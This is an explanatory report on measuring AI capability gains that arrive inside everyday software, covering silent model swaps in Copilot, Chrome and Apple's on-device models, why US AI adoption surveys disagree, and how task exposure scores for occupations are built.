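# Measuring AI capability gains that arrive inside ordinary software

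## What does it mean for AI to arrive inside ordinary software?

Embedded AI is artificial intelligence that a company supplies as a feature of software people use for some other purpose. Summaries of long email threads and autocomplete in a programmer's editor are embedded AI, but a chatbot that someone opens to talk to an AI is not. Most embedded AI released since 2023 runs on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text, code and, increasingly, actions in other software. The software vendor is the company that builds such a model into a product and sells it. The vendor may have trained the model itself or may rent it from another company.

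Economists and governments want to know how much work AI speeds up, and people who worry about misuse want to know where its abilities have spread. Both groups usually start by counting actions, such as taking out a subscription or answering yes in a survey. But someone whose email program starts to summarise messages has taken no such action. If there is a gain, it has no purchase date and often no price, and the person who benefits may not know about it.

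### From the model to the effect

"AI got better this year" can refer to what a model can do, what a product built on it can do, who has access to the product, who uses it, or what changes as a result. These are five steps in a sequence, and a gain can begin at any of them.

The capability of a model or a product is what it can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone does. A model's capability and a product's can change months apart. Microsoft sells an assistant called Copilot inside its office suite, Microsoft 365. According to Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026), the models behind the first Copilot were too weak to operate the applications, so the assistant could answer questions about a document but did badly when asked to change one. Over about a year, models became more reliable at edits that take several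 steps. On 22 April 2026 Microsoft made direct editing the default for Copilot customers. A test of the models alone would presumably have shown the improvement well before Word users could benefit from it.

Access to AI features changes on a separate schedule from their capabilities, and it can shrink. On 15 April, one week before that launch, people without a paid Copilot licence lost the assistant inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote, according to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*. The product therefore improved in the same month that some of its users lost it. On 8 January, by contrast, Google began to give everyone free use of Gmail's Help Me Write tool, which drafts an email from a short instruction and had been a paid service, as Fortune (2026) reported. For people who had never paid, that was a gain whether or not the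 tool itself had improved.

Use includes both adoption, which is whether a person or firm uses AI at all, and intensity, which is how much of their work adopters do with it. Microsoft reported that in the month around its April launch, tries per user per week rose by 52% in Word, 67% in Excel and 11% in PowerPoint. These figures measure intensity, but without a baseline, a 50% rise could mean an increase from two tries to three. People could also have tried more often because the first answer was poor, though this is less likely because the share of thumbs-up ratings rose too. Fortune reported a comparable figure from Google's internal data, that 70% of enterprise users of Help Me Write accepted its suggestion. Neither company's figures measure the effect of using AI, such as whether a report took less time or had fewer mistakes.

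Each instrument for measuring AI covers part of the chain from a model's capability to its use and effects. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, cover the model. Task exposure scores, which give the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or perform under a stated rule, also start from capability. Surveys mostly cover use, as does telemetry, the records that software automatically produces about its own use, but each vendor holds telemetry only for its own products. Experiments compare people who have a product with people who lack it, so they measure effects, but only for the product as it was during the trial. National productivity statistics cover only effects, mixed with those of everything else that happened in the economy. If a vendor puts a better model behind a feature that a whole office already uses, an adoption survey will show the same result before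 and after the change.

### Four routes into a product

A vendor can switch a feature on for everybody and let those who object switch it off. Google did this in Classroom, the software in which teachers set and mark assignments. From 10 August 2026 Google opened the Classroom version of Gemini, its family of AI models, to students of all ages, with the Gemini tab on by default. The default applies only to students whose administrators have already granted them access to Gemini, and the feature stays off where an administrator had turned it off for students. An administrator's earlier decision therefore determines whether every pupil in a school gets the feature. Consumer software may have no administrator. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, and free AI summaries of long threads began to reach them in January 2026, first in the United States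 and in English.

A second route is for the vendor to keep the feature the same and replace the model behind it. This is a silent model change if the name and price stay the same and the vendor does not notify users. Google's Chrome browser is close to a pure example. It can run a small language model, Gemini Nano, which web pages use to summarise or proofread text. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, revised 12 November 2026), Chrome checks for a new version of the model when it starts, downloads it in the background while the old one keeps working, and then switches over without interruption. Web pages cannot query which version they are using, and users can find it only by opening one of the browser's internal pages.

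Office software used to be nearly as opaque. Summers (2024), in *How Microsoft deploys foundation models*, wrote on Microsoft's behalf that Copilot ran on a combination of models and that the company would adopt any model it could show was an improvement. A customer asked under the post whether Microsoft told customers about such changes, and the reply was that it typically had not made this kind of information available. Another customer had tried to identify the model from gaps in its output. Word's drafting tool seemed to have no information from after October 2021, and when he requested political news from the autumn of 2024, the text it produced named a fictional incumbent, President Jane Doe.

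Vendors now advertise many of these changes. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which covered Word, Excel and PowerPoint among other applications. Microsoft's *AI at Work Roadmap* lists eight announcements of new language models in Copilot between mid-April and 1 September 2026, with some models from OpenAI and some from its competitor Anthropic. But an announcement on a company's website doesn't notify the person working in a spreadsheet. That person may not have chosen the new model either, since Quartz (2026) reported that Copilot can select GPT-5.6 itself when the system determines that the model fits the task.

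Those Anthropic models belong to a third route, in which a software vendor calls another company's model. The vendor's product sends the user's request to a model that the other company built and often operates, then returns the answer under the vendor's brand. On 7 January 2026 Microsoft began to enable Anthropic's Claude models by default for most of its commercial customers, but left them off by default in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the European Free Trade Association. Users can check the labels in Copilot to see when Claude is in use. For Excel and PowerPoint, Microsoft later turned on a separate Anthropic setting by default for European and British organisations that opened their accounts after 25 March 2026, and told older customers to check their own default. Two British firms with the same licence may therefore have different models behind the same button because one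 signed up later.

Software can often gain a new AI supplier because its administrators did nothing. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), gave them from 9 July to 24 July to refuse models that OpenAI itself operates. Microsoft would then turn the models on unless they had refused. A single feature can also use more than one model. According to Microsoft, Copilot's Researcher tool can write a report with one model and then improve it with another.

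The fourth route puts the model on the user's own phone or computer. Apple builds a language model into its operating systems and lets other companies' apps use it. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* describes a new version in its February 2026 entry that is better at following instructions and using software tools. Users get it when they update to iOS 26.4 or the matching Mac release. Another replacement comes with iOS 27. An app that uses the model can therefore become more capable without any change by its developer. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to record the old model's output before the change, because they can't go back to that model afterwards outside Apple's beta programme. Anyone who wanted to measure the gain would need to do the same.

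On-device models also vary from one machine to the next. Chrome downloads a version of Gemini Nano with either about 4 billion or about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough gauge of its size), depending on the speed of the graphics processor. Computers that don't meet the requirements get no model, and Chrome deletes the model if disk space runs low. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that checks of a second Mac and a colleague's laptop did not find the file on either. The number of Chrome installations is therefore a poor guide to how many people have the model. Because the model runs on the device, there may also be no central log of requests like the one a cloud service keeps.

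The routes overlap in practice. Chrome silently swaps the models it runs on the device, and Copilot combines default settings with suppliers' models that keep changing. According to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, an app can use the same interface to reach Apple's own model or a cloud model such as Claude, and can switch between models mid-session.

### The AI effect

Part of the difficulty is that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably, a pattern known as the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an "odd paradox" in which successful programs were absorbed into the fields that found them useful and became "silent partners alongside other problem-solving approaches", while AI researchers were left with the unsolved problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in 2006 that technologies often lose the label once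 they are widely used. Speech recognition and reading printed text from images were core problems of AI research for decades, but most people who dictate a message or scan a receipt now see them as ordinary phone features.

Two reasonable counts of AI users in Gmail can differ widely. Google counts the spam filter and the older one-tap Smart Replies as AI. By that definition, nearly every Gmail user was already using AI before Gemini arrived, though probably few of them would have said so.

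A count that relies on the AI label misses features roughly in proportion to how ordinary they have become, so it misses the most where AI has spread furthest. It also distorts growth, because if a feature loses the label while it gains users, the count can stay flat as use rises. Marketing causes the opposite error, since a vendor that sells AI has a reason to label features as AI even when they contain little of it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, because the first grows as a feature ages and the second is likely to be largest at launch.

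Survey respondents can only report the AI use they notice, however well they define AI. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, the economist Goldschlag warns that workers may use AI inside specialised software without knowing it, so surveys understate its spread. Goldschlag also warns that respondents' understanding of the term changes as the technology does.

### An invented accounting firm

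As a made-up example, suppose an accounting firm has 50 staff and pays $20 per seat each month for an office suite, or $1,000 in total. In month 1, the vendor turns on an assistant by default, and it saves 2% of the firm's hours, or one person's working time. In month 7, the vendor installs a stronger model without changing the name or price, and the saving rises to 4%, or two people's time. Over the first year, the saving averages 3%, or one and a half person-years. The software bill for that year is $12,000, the same as it would have been without the assistant.

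The saving is the product of four quantities:

hours saved = share of staff with access × share of those who use the assistant × share of their time that goes on tasks they do with it × share of time saved on those tasks

Many combinations give a 2% saving in staff time. For example, suppose all staff have access to the assistant, half of them use it, and those users spend a fifth of their time on tasks they do with it. If each task takes 20% less time, the saving is 2% (1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02). If the stronger model cuts the time by 40% instead, the saving is 4%.

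| | Before month 1 | Months 1 to 6 | From month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per seat per month | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Staff with access | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Staff who use the assistant | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of users' time on tasks done with it | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Time saved on those tasks | none | 20% | 40% |
| Hours saved across the firm | none | 2% | 4% |

In month 7, adoption, intensity and the invoice all stay the same. Staff may notice that drafts need fewer corrections, but they have no reason to connect this with a new model. Price statisticians would have to decide whether a $20 seat with the assistant is still the same product as a $20 seat without it. The firm's gain depends on whether staff use the free hours to take on more clients or go home earlier. In a real firm, someone would have to measure the 2% and 4% figures, and the best time to measure the first is before month 7,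 while the old model is still running.

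## How many people and firms use AI, and why do the answers differ so much?

About 9% of American firms used AI in the middle of 2025, by the US Census Bureau's count. A survey of executives that November put the figure at 78%. AI use grew in between, but not nearly that fast. The two surveys went to different people, who answered different questions, and the statisticians added up the answers in different ways.

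Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three American surveys for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Census Bureau sends firms the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a short questionnaire about how business is going. In the Real-Time Population Survey, economists ask adults aged 18 to 64 about their own work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends the Survey of Business Uncertainty to senior executives. The 78% comes from this last survey, as part of a four-country project that *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes. A fourth source is Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software and searches its customers' spending records for payments to AI companies.

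| Source | Who or what supplies the answer | What counts as use | How the total is weighted | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, old question | One person per firm | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | Each firm counts once | About 10%, autumn 2025 |
| Census survey, new question | One person per firm | AI in any business function, last two weeks | Each firm counts once | 17%, November 2025 |
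| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI for one's job, no period given | Each worker counts once | 41%, November 2025 |
| Ramp | Payment records | A payment for an AI product during the month | Share of businesses in Ramp's records | 47%, December 2025 |
| Executive survey, language models only | Senior executives | The firm uses large language models | By number of employees | 54%, November 2025 |
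| Executive survey, all AI | Senior executives | The firm uses AI | By number of employees | 78%, November 2025 |

### Counting firms or counting jobs

Nearly all American firms are small, but most people work for large ones. According to Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and provide 27% of jobs, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. Large firms also use AI more. A survey that counted each firm once would therefore report a lower rate of AI use than one that weighted firms by number of employees, even if every firm gave both surveys the same answers.

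Census data from the autumn of 2026 give an idea of the size of this effect. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, 33.5% of those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. The four size classes below 50 employees average about 22.6%. Weighted by Allen's shares of firms and then by his shares of jobs, these rates give:

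by firms: 0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23%

by jobs: 0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%

Allen thinks the surveys disagree probably mostly because they differ in sampling and in the unit of analysis. Census Bureau figures published a month after his note suggest that weighting explains only part of the disagreement. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, so weighting closes 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%.

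Some of the remaining 46 points must come from what people count as AI. When the executives answered about large language models alone, the rate was 54%. The executives, month and weights were the same for both definitions, so the wider definition alone adds 24 points. It can include forecasting or fraud-detection software that a firm has had for years.

Executives may also be more ready to say yes. Allen notes that senior leaders have lately been under pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas soon after ChatGPT appeared they may have been under pressure not to report it, because firms were worried about security. The people who fill in the Census form often know less about their firm's AI use, and in late 2025, 10% to 11% of them answered that they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Even if all of those firms had used it, the Census rate would have been about 29%,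 which isn't enough to close the gap.

Surveys that reach mainly large employers can produce even higher figures. The consultancy McKinsey found in mid-2026 that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of the 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and that McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world output. The figure is informative about big companies, but it would be a mistake to apply it to small businesses.

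In all of these firm surveys, one employee who uses AI once can make the whole company count as an adopter, so a company of 10,000 is much more likely to count than a company of five. Worker surveys avoid this problem, but their results depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In the November 2025 Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily.

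The time period in the question has a similar effect. The Census Bureau asks firms about the last two weeks, Ramp looks at one month, and the worker survey's basic question has no time period. A firm that uses AI only to prepare its year-end accounts counts as a user in January but not in June under a two-week rule, and counts as a user all year under a looser one.

### The Census Bureau rewrites its question

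The Census survey has by far the largest sample of these sources, at about 1.2 million employers outside farming. The Bureau divides them into six groups and contacts a different group every two weeks, so each business is surveyed every twelve weeks for a year. From September 2023, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks.

The narrow wording was partly deliberate. Allen describes it as a conservative choice to capture significant uses of AI, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts the original question with simple tasks such as drafting emails. So the Bureau designed its main measure of AI in business to leave out much of what embedded AI does.

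Respondents had other difficulties with the question. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* request to the White House budget office, which must approve federal questionnaires, refers to cognitive testing, in which researchers interview people about how they understand a question. According to the Bureau's explanation for the eventual change, quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, some people interviewed didn't think of their business as producing goods or services, so they assumed the question was meant for someone else. Others first answered no, then revealed as they talked that they used AI in hiring, accounting, project management or research, or "with AI tools provided as part of software workflows".

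That last group is direct evidence that a survey can miss embedded AI even when the respondent is able to describe it. Their use came out only in conversation, and an ordinary survey form has no interviewer to ask further questions after someone answers no.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI use, replacing "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions". The measured rate had climbed slowly to about 10% under the old question and was 17% under the new one. It rose to 24.6% over the following eleven months, according to the table of Census results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a consultancy that tracks the survey. The rewording therefore added about 7 percentage points, roughly as much as the next eleven months of growth.

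The jump varied a good deal by industry. In professional services, which include law and accounting, Allen found a rise of 10.6 percentage points, or 47%. In manufacturing, the rise was 7.5 points, but that was an increase of 159%. Manufacturers produce goods, so the old wording would not have confused them, and their AI was probably in the office rather than on the factory floor.

The new question improved the survey, but its results can't be compared with the earlier ones. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, who had criticised the old wording for most of a year, reports that a Census economist opposed the change because the Bureau would have to restart its trend. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart of the old series, by the asset manager Apollo, in which AI use among the largest firms appeared to be falling from around 14% to around 12%. Under the new wording, about 30% of firms in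 the same size class said yes by February 2026, and about 40% by October. It is now impossible to tell whether large firms cut back for a few weeks in the summer of 2025, but no lasting decline followed.

The Bureau ran a longer set of AI questions alongside the new core question from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered this supplement, a response rate of around 10%. Because so few firms replied, the accuracy of the results depends on the weights and on whether the firms that answered resemble those that didn't.

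The 18% and 32% above come from the supplement. In it, firms also reported which of 15 business functions they used AI in, and 57% of users named three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). A firm whose accounting package starts to sort invoices automatically and a firm that rebuilds its customer service around AI would both answer yes to the core question, and the list of functions is the only part of the survey that begins to distinguish them.

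The supplement also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and 23% of firms said yes, compared with 18% that reported using AI in a business function. According to a summary of the paper by TinyFish, an AI company, 14.4% of firms reported both, 6.8% reported only use by workers, and 2.5% reported only use by the firm. The same person answered both questions for each firm, so at the 6.8%, the person responding for the firm knew that workers used AI. TinyFish also points out that one question covered two weeks and the other six months. Some of the 6.8% may not have used AI in the two weeks before they answered.

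The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Since the collection that began on 19 October, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets. The examples also changed, from mostly techniques, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to mostly uses, such as data analysis, marketing and pricing. The new name might discourage people from reporting use, while the new examples might remind them of uses they would otherwise forget, so the two effects could cancel out.

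The first two readings under this wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, the second for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, the newest in Kent Applied's table. The rate had been rising by about half a point per survey since July, so the first reading is perhaps a point below the trend. That is well within the survey's normal variation. For example, the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026 with no change in the question.

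### Why American firms seemed to trail Europe's

For a couple of years, surveys of American workers found that 35% to 40% of them used AI on the job, while the Census survey found that 5% to 7% of American firms used it. The comparison with Europe was also puzzling, because American workers reported more AI use than European workers even though American firms reported less than European firms.

The figures for workers look fairly solid. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions of roughly 3,000 employed people in each of seven countries in January and February 2026. In the United States, 43% used generative AI for their job, compared with 32% across the six European countries, where the rate ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain.

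The same economists traced the differences between firm surveys to the wording of the questions, in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The European Union's survey gives firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Of the firms that say yes, only about 21% use AI in production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising the business and 23% for accounting. In Europe the any-purpose rate is on average five times the production rate. The old American question asked only about production, and on that measure 7% of US firms used AI in early 2025, against about 4% in the EU.

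The economists then used the European pattern to estimate that 34% of American firms would have said yes to a broad question in early 2025. When the Census Bureau did broaden its question, 17% said yes. The share rose, as the economists expected, but only to half their estimate. The gap is larger if the estimate starts from the 10% of firms that were saying yes to the old question by October 2025, because the same method then gives 45%.

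They suspect that the gap comes from the form of the American question, which is a single general one with a handful of examples. A list of eight technologies can prompt firms somewhat as an interviewer would, because a firm that would say no to "AI" may realise that it uses speech recognition or automatic text generation when it sees those words. This explanation is plausible and fits what happened in the Census interviews. But it leaves out the possibility that American firms spread AI across their departments differently from European ones, in which case the 34% is not a good estimate. The supplement's more detailed questions don't settle the matter. Adding up TinyFish's three groups gives about 24% of firms with any AI use, by the firm or by its workers, which is higher than 18% but still well below 34%. Firm size doesn't explain the gap, because leaving firms with fewer than ten employees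 out of the American data, as the European survey does, changes little.

Another comparison gives more reason to doubt the firm survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment. In November 2025, 41% of workers also said they used generative AI for their jobs. The match is misleading because the Census figure counts everyone employed at a firm where anybody uses AI. Both numbers could be right only if practically every employee of those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did.

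The populations differ because the Census survey excludes government bodies and self-employed people with no staff. Online worker surveys may also attract people who like technology, although Bick and colleagues found that their estimate of ChatGPT use was close to one from a survey that recruited people by postal address. Most likely, the person who fills in a firm's form doesn't know about much of their colleagues' AI use. The Census Bureau has since asked workers too, in a March 2026 household survey, as Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reports.

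Results from worker surveys also fluctuate. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) puts the Real-Time Population Survey's rate for use at work at 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* shows that the rate was back down to 40.5% by August, and that the share of all work hours spent using generative AI had fallen from 6.3% to 5.3%. The Census rate for firms rose over the same summer. Use among workers may really have fallen, but sampling noise or August holidays seem likelier to me than a tenth of users stopping within three months.

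### What payment records add

Ramp's index counts a business as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product or service, so it doesn't depend on what people remember or what they call AI. The rate was 46.6% in December 2025, compared with about 18% in the Census survey. Benaich gives 55.9% for September 2026, from a sample of more than 85,000 businesses.

This is more than half of the businesses in Ramp's records, and firms that manage their spending through Ramp are probably not typical American firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates the result by describing it as more than half of all businesses. Kharazian blamed the gap between his figures and the government's on the Census Bureau's wording. The wording has since changed, but the gap was still almost 29 points in December 2025.

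Ramp's figure is far above the Census figure, though it should be lower if Ramp's customers resemble other firms. Ramp's records leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed notes, while the Census count could include bundled AI. A firm whose only AI is the assistant in its office suite therefore does not show up as a user in Ramp's records. Kharazian says that Ramp probably undercounts businesses that get Google's Gemini at no extra charge with their Workspace plans. Google's measured share in December was 4.3%, against 36.8% for OpenAI, and part of that difference must come from how the two companies charge. Either Ramp's customers are unusual or the people who answer the Census overlook a great deal of AI use, and probably both are true.

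Bundling can even lower the Ramp index when AI use hasn't fallen. If a firm cancels a separate AI writing tool when its office suite adds one that is just as good, Ramp counts the firm as a non-adopter even though its staff use AI as much as before. Such cases should become more common as vendors move paid AI features into ordinary subscriptions, as Google did with Help Me Write.

### Use that people do not recognise

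The worker surveys define generative AI, giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Bick and colleagues point out that someone who reads the AI summary above a page of search results may not think of that as generative AI, so they treat their rates as a lower bound.

A late-2024 survey by the polling company Gallup and its partner Telescope found a wide gap between how many American adults use AI and how many realise it. The researchers asked about six kinds of everyday product that they classed as AI-enabled, including navigation apps, weather apps, streaming services and online shops. In the previous week 99% of people had used at least one, but 64% did not realise they were using AI, which leaves about 36% who did.

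This result depends heavily on the researchers' definition of AI. Because it included weather apps and online shops, 99% was close to guaranteed. Someone who checks the forecast and says they don't use AI may not have noticed the AI in the app, or may just define AI more narrowly, as many engineers would. So the 36% can't be applied to people who use a writing assistant with "AI" on the button. They are surely more likely to recognize that they're using AI, though I know of no good measurement of this.

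The effect on a survey is easy to write down. Some people who use AI say that they don't, and some who don't use it say that they do:

reported rate = true rate × share of users who recognise their use + (1 − true rate) × false-yes rate

Suppose half of a workforce uses AI, 40% of those users recognise that they do, and the false-yes rate (the share of non-users who say they use AI) is zero. The survey will show 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the workforce using AI. If recognition then rises to 50%, perhaps because the vendor has put a coloured star next to the feature, the survey will show 25%, an increase of a quarter, even though the number of users hasn't changed.

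Reported use can also stay flat while true use rises. If true use rises from 50% to 60%, but the share of users who recognize that they are using AI falls from 40% to 33% because the feature has come to seem ordinary, the reported rate stays at 20%. False yeses also distort the results, especially when few people use AI. If 5% of people use AI and 5% of non-users wrongly say they do, about half or more of the people who say yes are mistaken.

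A survey gives one number, but the formula has three unknowns. If there are no false yeses, the newest Census reading of 25% could mean that true use is 25% and all users recognize that they use AI, or that true use is 50% and only half of users recognize it. The reported rate is then a minimum for true use, but it doesn't show how much higher true use is.

Recognition alone could in principle also explain the rise in the Census rate from 17.3% to 24.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026. If 35% of firms had used AI throughout, the share of them that recognised it would have had to rise from about 49% to about 70%. I doubt that recognition explains the whole rise, because Ramp's rate also rose, by about a fifth between December and September. Ramp counts payments, which don't depend on whether anyone recognises AI. The Census rate rose by about a third over roughly the same months.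 The two samples are too different to treat the gap as a measure of growing recognition, but growing recognition may account for some of it.

In the invented accounting firm, where 25 of 50 staff use the assistant in their office suite, the result would depend almost entirely on which survey the firm received. The managing partner would answer yes to an executive survey, and that answer would count for all 50 jobs. The Census form might reach an office manager who thinks of the assistant as part of the email program and answers no. If 40% of the users recognised the assistant as AI, a worker survey would find ten users, or 20% of the staff. Ramp would record the same $1,000 a month going to the same office software company as before, and no AI spending.

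Those answers need not change when the stronger model arrives in month 7. But if the vendor adds a banner saying that the assistant is now smarter, five more of the 25 users might realise what they have been using. The worker survey would then show AI use at the firm rising from 20% to 30%. The real gain that month would be in the time the assistant saves, but the survey would record it as an increase in users, even though the number of users hadn't changed.

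## What can be learned from scoring which tasks AI could do?

To produce task exposure scores, researchers judge from a written job description which parts of the job AI could speed up. The scores don't depend on what people say about their own work, so they avoid a limit of surveys, which can only count AI that somebody notices.

### From a task list to a score

In American studies, the job descriptions usually come from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists some 19,000 tasks across about 1,000 occupations. Researchers score every task by a fixed rule, then add up the weighted scores to get a figure for each occupation. To get a figure for an industry, they average its occupations, weighted by the number of people in each.

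The most widely used rule comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which sorted O*NET tasks into three classes. The test was whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Three of the paper's four authors were at OpenAI.

- E0, no exposure: AI can't halve the time, or can do so only by lowering the quality.
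- E1, direct exposure: a language model alone, in a chat window such as ChatGPT's, can halve the time.
- E2, exposure through software: the model alone can't halve the time, but additional software built on top of it could.

People and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 both rated the tasks. They had to imagine a model that handled only text, could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year. They also had to assume that the worker had average skill and a laptop. They first labelled tasks that depend on images as E3, a category that the analysis then merged with E2.

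The paper has three summary measures. Alpha (α) counts only E1 tasks, beta (β) adds half of the E2 tasks, and zeta (ζ) adds all of them. Tasks that O*NET calls core get twice the weight of supplemental ones. As an illustration, here is an invented accountant's job with five tasks and plausible labels:

| Task | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Write letters to clients | 2 | E1 |
| Match payments to invoices in the firm's ledger | 2 | E2 |
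| Meet clients in person | 2 | E0 |
| Look up this year's tax rules | 1 | E2 |
| Count stock in a client's warehouse | 1 | E0 |

The weights add up to 8, so:

α = 2 / 8 = 25%

β = (2 + 0.5 × 3) / 8 ≈ 44%

ζ = (2 + 3) / 8 = 62.5%

If the accounting firm from the earlier sections has 40 such accountants and 10 staff whose tasks are all E0, its β is 0.8 × 44%, or 35%. This doesn't mean that AI could save 35% of the firm's hours. The weights depend on whether a task is core, which is only loosely related to how long it takes, and the label shows that AI could save at least half the time on a task, but not exactly how much.

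### How much the added software matters

Eloundou and colleagues found that about 15% of all O*NET tasks were directly exposed to the model. When they also counted tasks that would need software built on the model, the share rose to 47% by the human ratings and 56% by GPT-4's, so the software added at least twice as much exposure as the model alone. By the human ratings, 3% of American workers were in jobs where the model alone could speed up more than half of the tasks, compared with up to 49% when the software was included.

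This gap is an early estimate of what embedding could add, because much of the software the raters had to imagine has since become a feature of ordinary products. Their instructions gave examples such as searching an organisation's own documents, summarising long files, and suggesting replies for customer service agents within the system they already use to talk to customers. Similarly, a chatbot that can't see the accountant's ledger can't match payments to invoices, but an assistant inside the accounting package can.

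The estimate is generous in counting a task whenever it was "easy to imagine" software that would do the job, whether or not the software existed or a firm would buy it. Some of that software would also be a separate product, such as a legal research tool. But people may use a model more when it sits next to the document they are working on, even for tasks they could already do in a chat window, and the gap between E1 and E2 can't include that extra use.

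The raters also had trouble telling the two classes apart. People and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but two raters who each picked 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.22 for α and 0.65 for ζ. The raters therefore agreed much more on whether AI could help at all than on whether it would need extra software, and the size of the gap depends on the second judgement.

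The decision to count an E2 task as half exposed is a convention too. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, varied it, and also had seven freely downloadable models rescore the tasks under a 2026 version of the rule. They then counted American workers in occupations with a score above 0.5:

| Credit for tasks that need added software | 2023 scores | 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
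| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With the 2023 scores, the answer ranges from about 4% to 57% of workers, depending only on how much credit the index gives the software. Mouchel and colleagues point out that data can't settle the right amount of credit, because it depends on what the index is for. Someone who wants to know what a chatbot can do today would give the software no credit, while someone planning ten years of training programmes might give it full credit.

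The range is about half as wide in the 2026 scores, perhaps partly because the standalone system has changed. The 2026 rule assumes an AI that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own account, so looking up this year's tax rules would now probably count as direct exposure. But the new scores also come from different models with different instructions, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from progress in AI.

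### Scores from abilities and scores from use

In 2021, before ChatGPT, the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans published an index that scores occupations by the abilities they require rather than by their tasks. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), they mapped documented AI capabilities to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that AI also has. Goldschlag notes that they used official employment statistics to extend the scores to industries and places. Since an ability such as reading comprehension is the same whatever program someone is using, the index doesn't distinguish E1 from E2 and can't show what software would add.

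Observed exposure starts from records of what people actually do with AI. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. Despite the name, this was a free chatbot and not the Copilot in Word and Excel. The researchers had a language model match each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks and shared between occupations. They did this once for what the user wanted and once for what the AI did. For each occupation, they then calculated:

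applicability = sum over work activities of (covered × completion rate × scope × weight)

"Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use, and 0 otherwise. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI seems to have finished the job. Scope is the share of conversations in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight is the activity's importance to the occupation. A covered activity with a completion rate of 0.8, a scope of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 would add 0.04 to the score. The final score is the average of two versions, one based on users' goals and one on the AI's actions.

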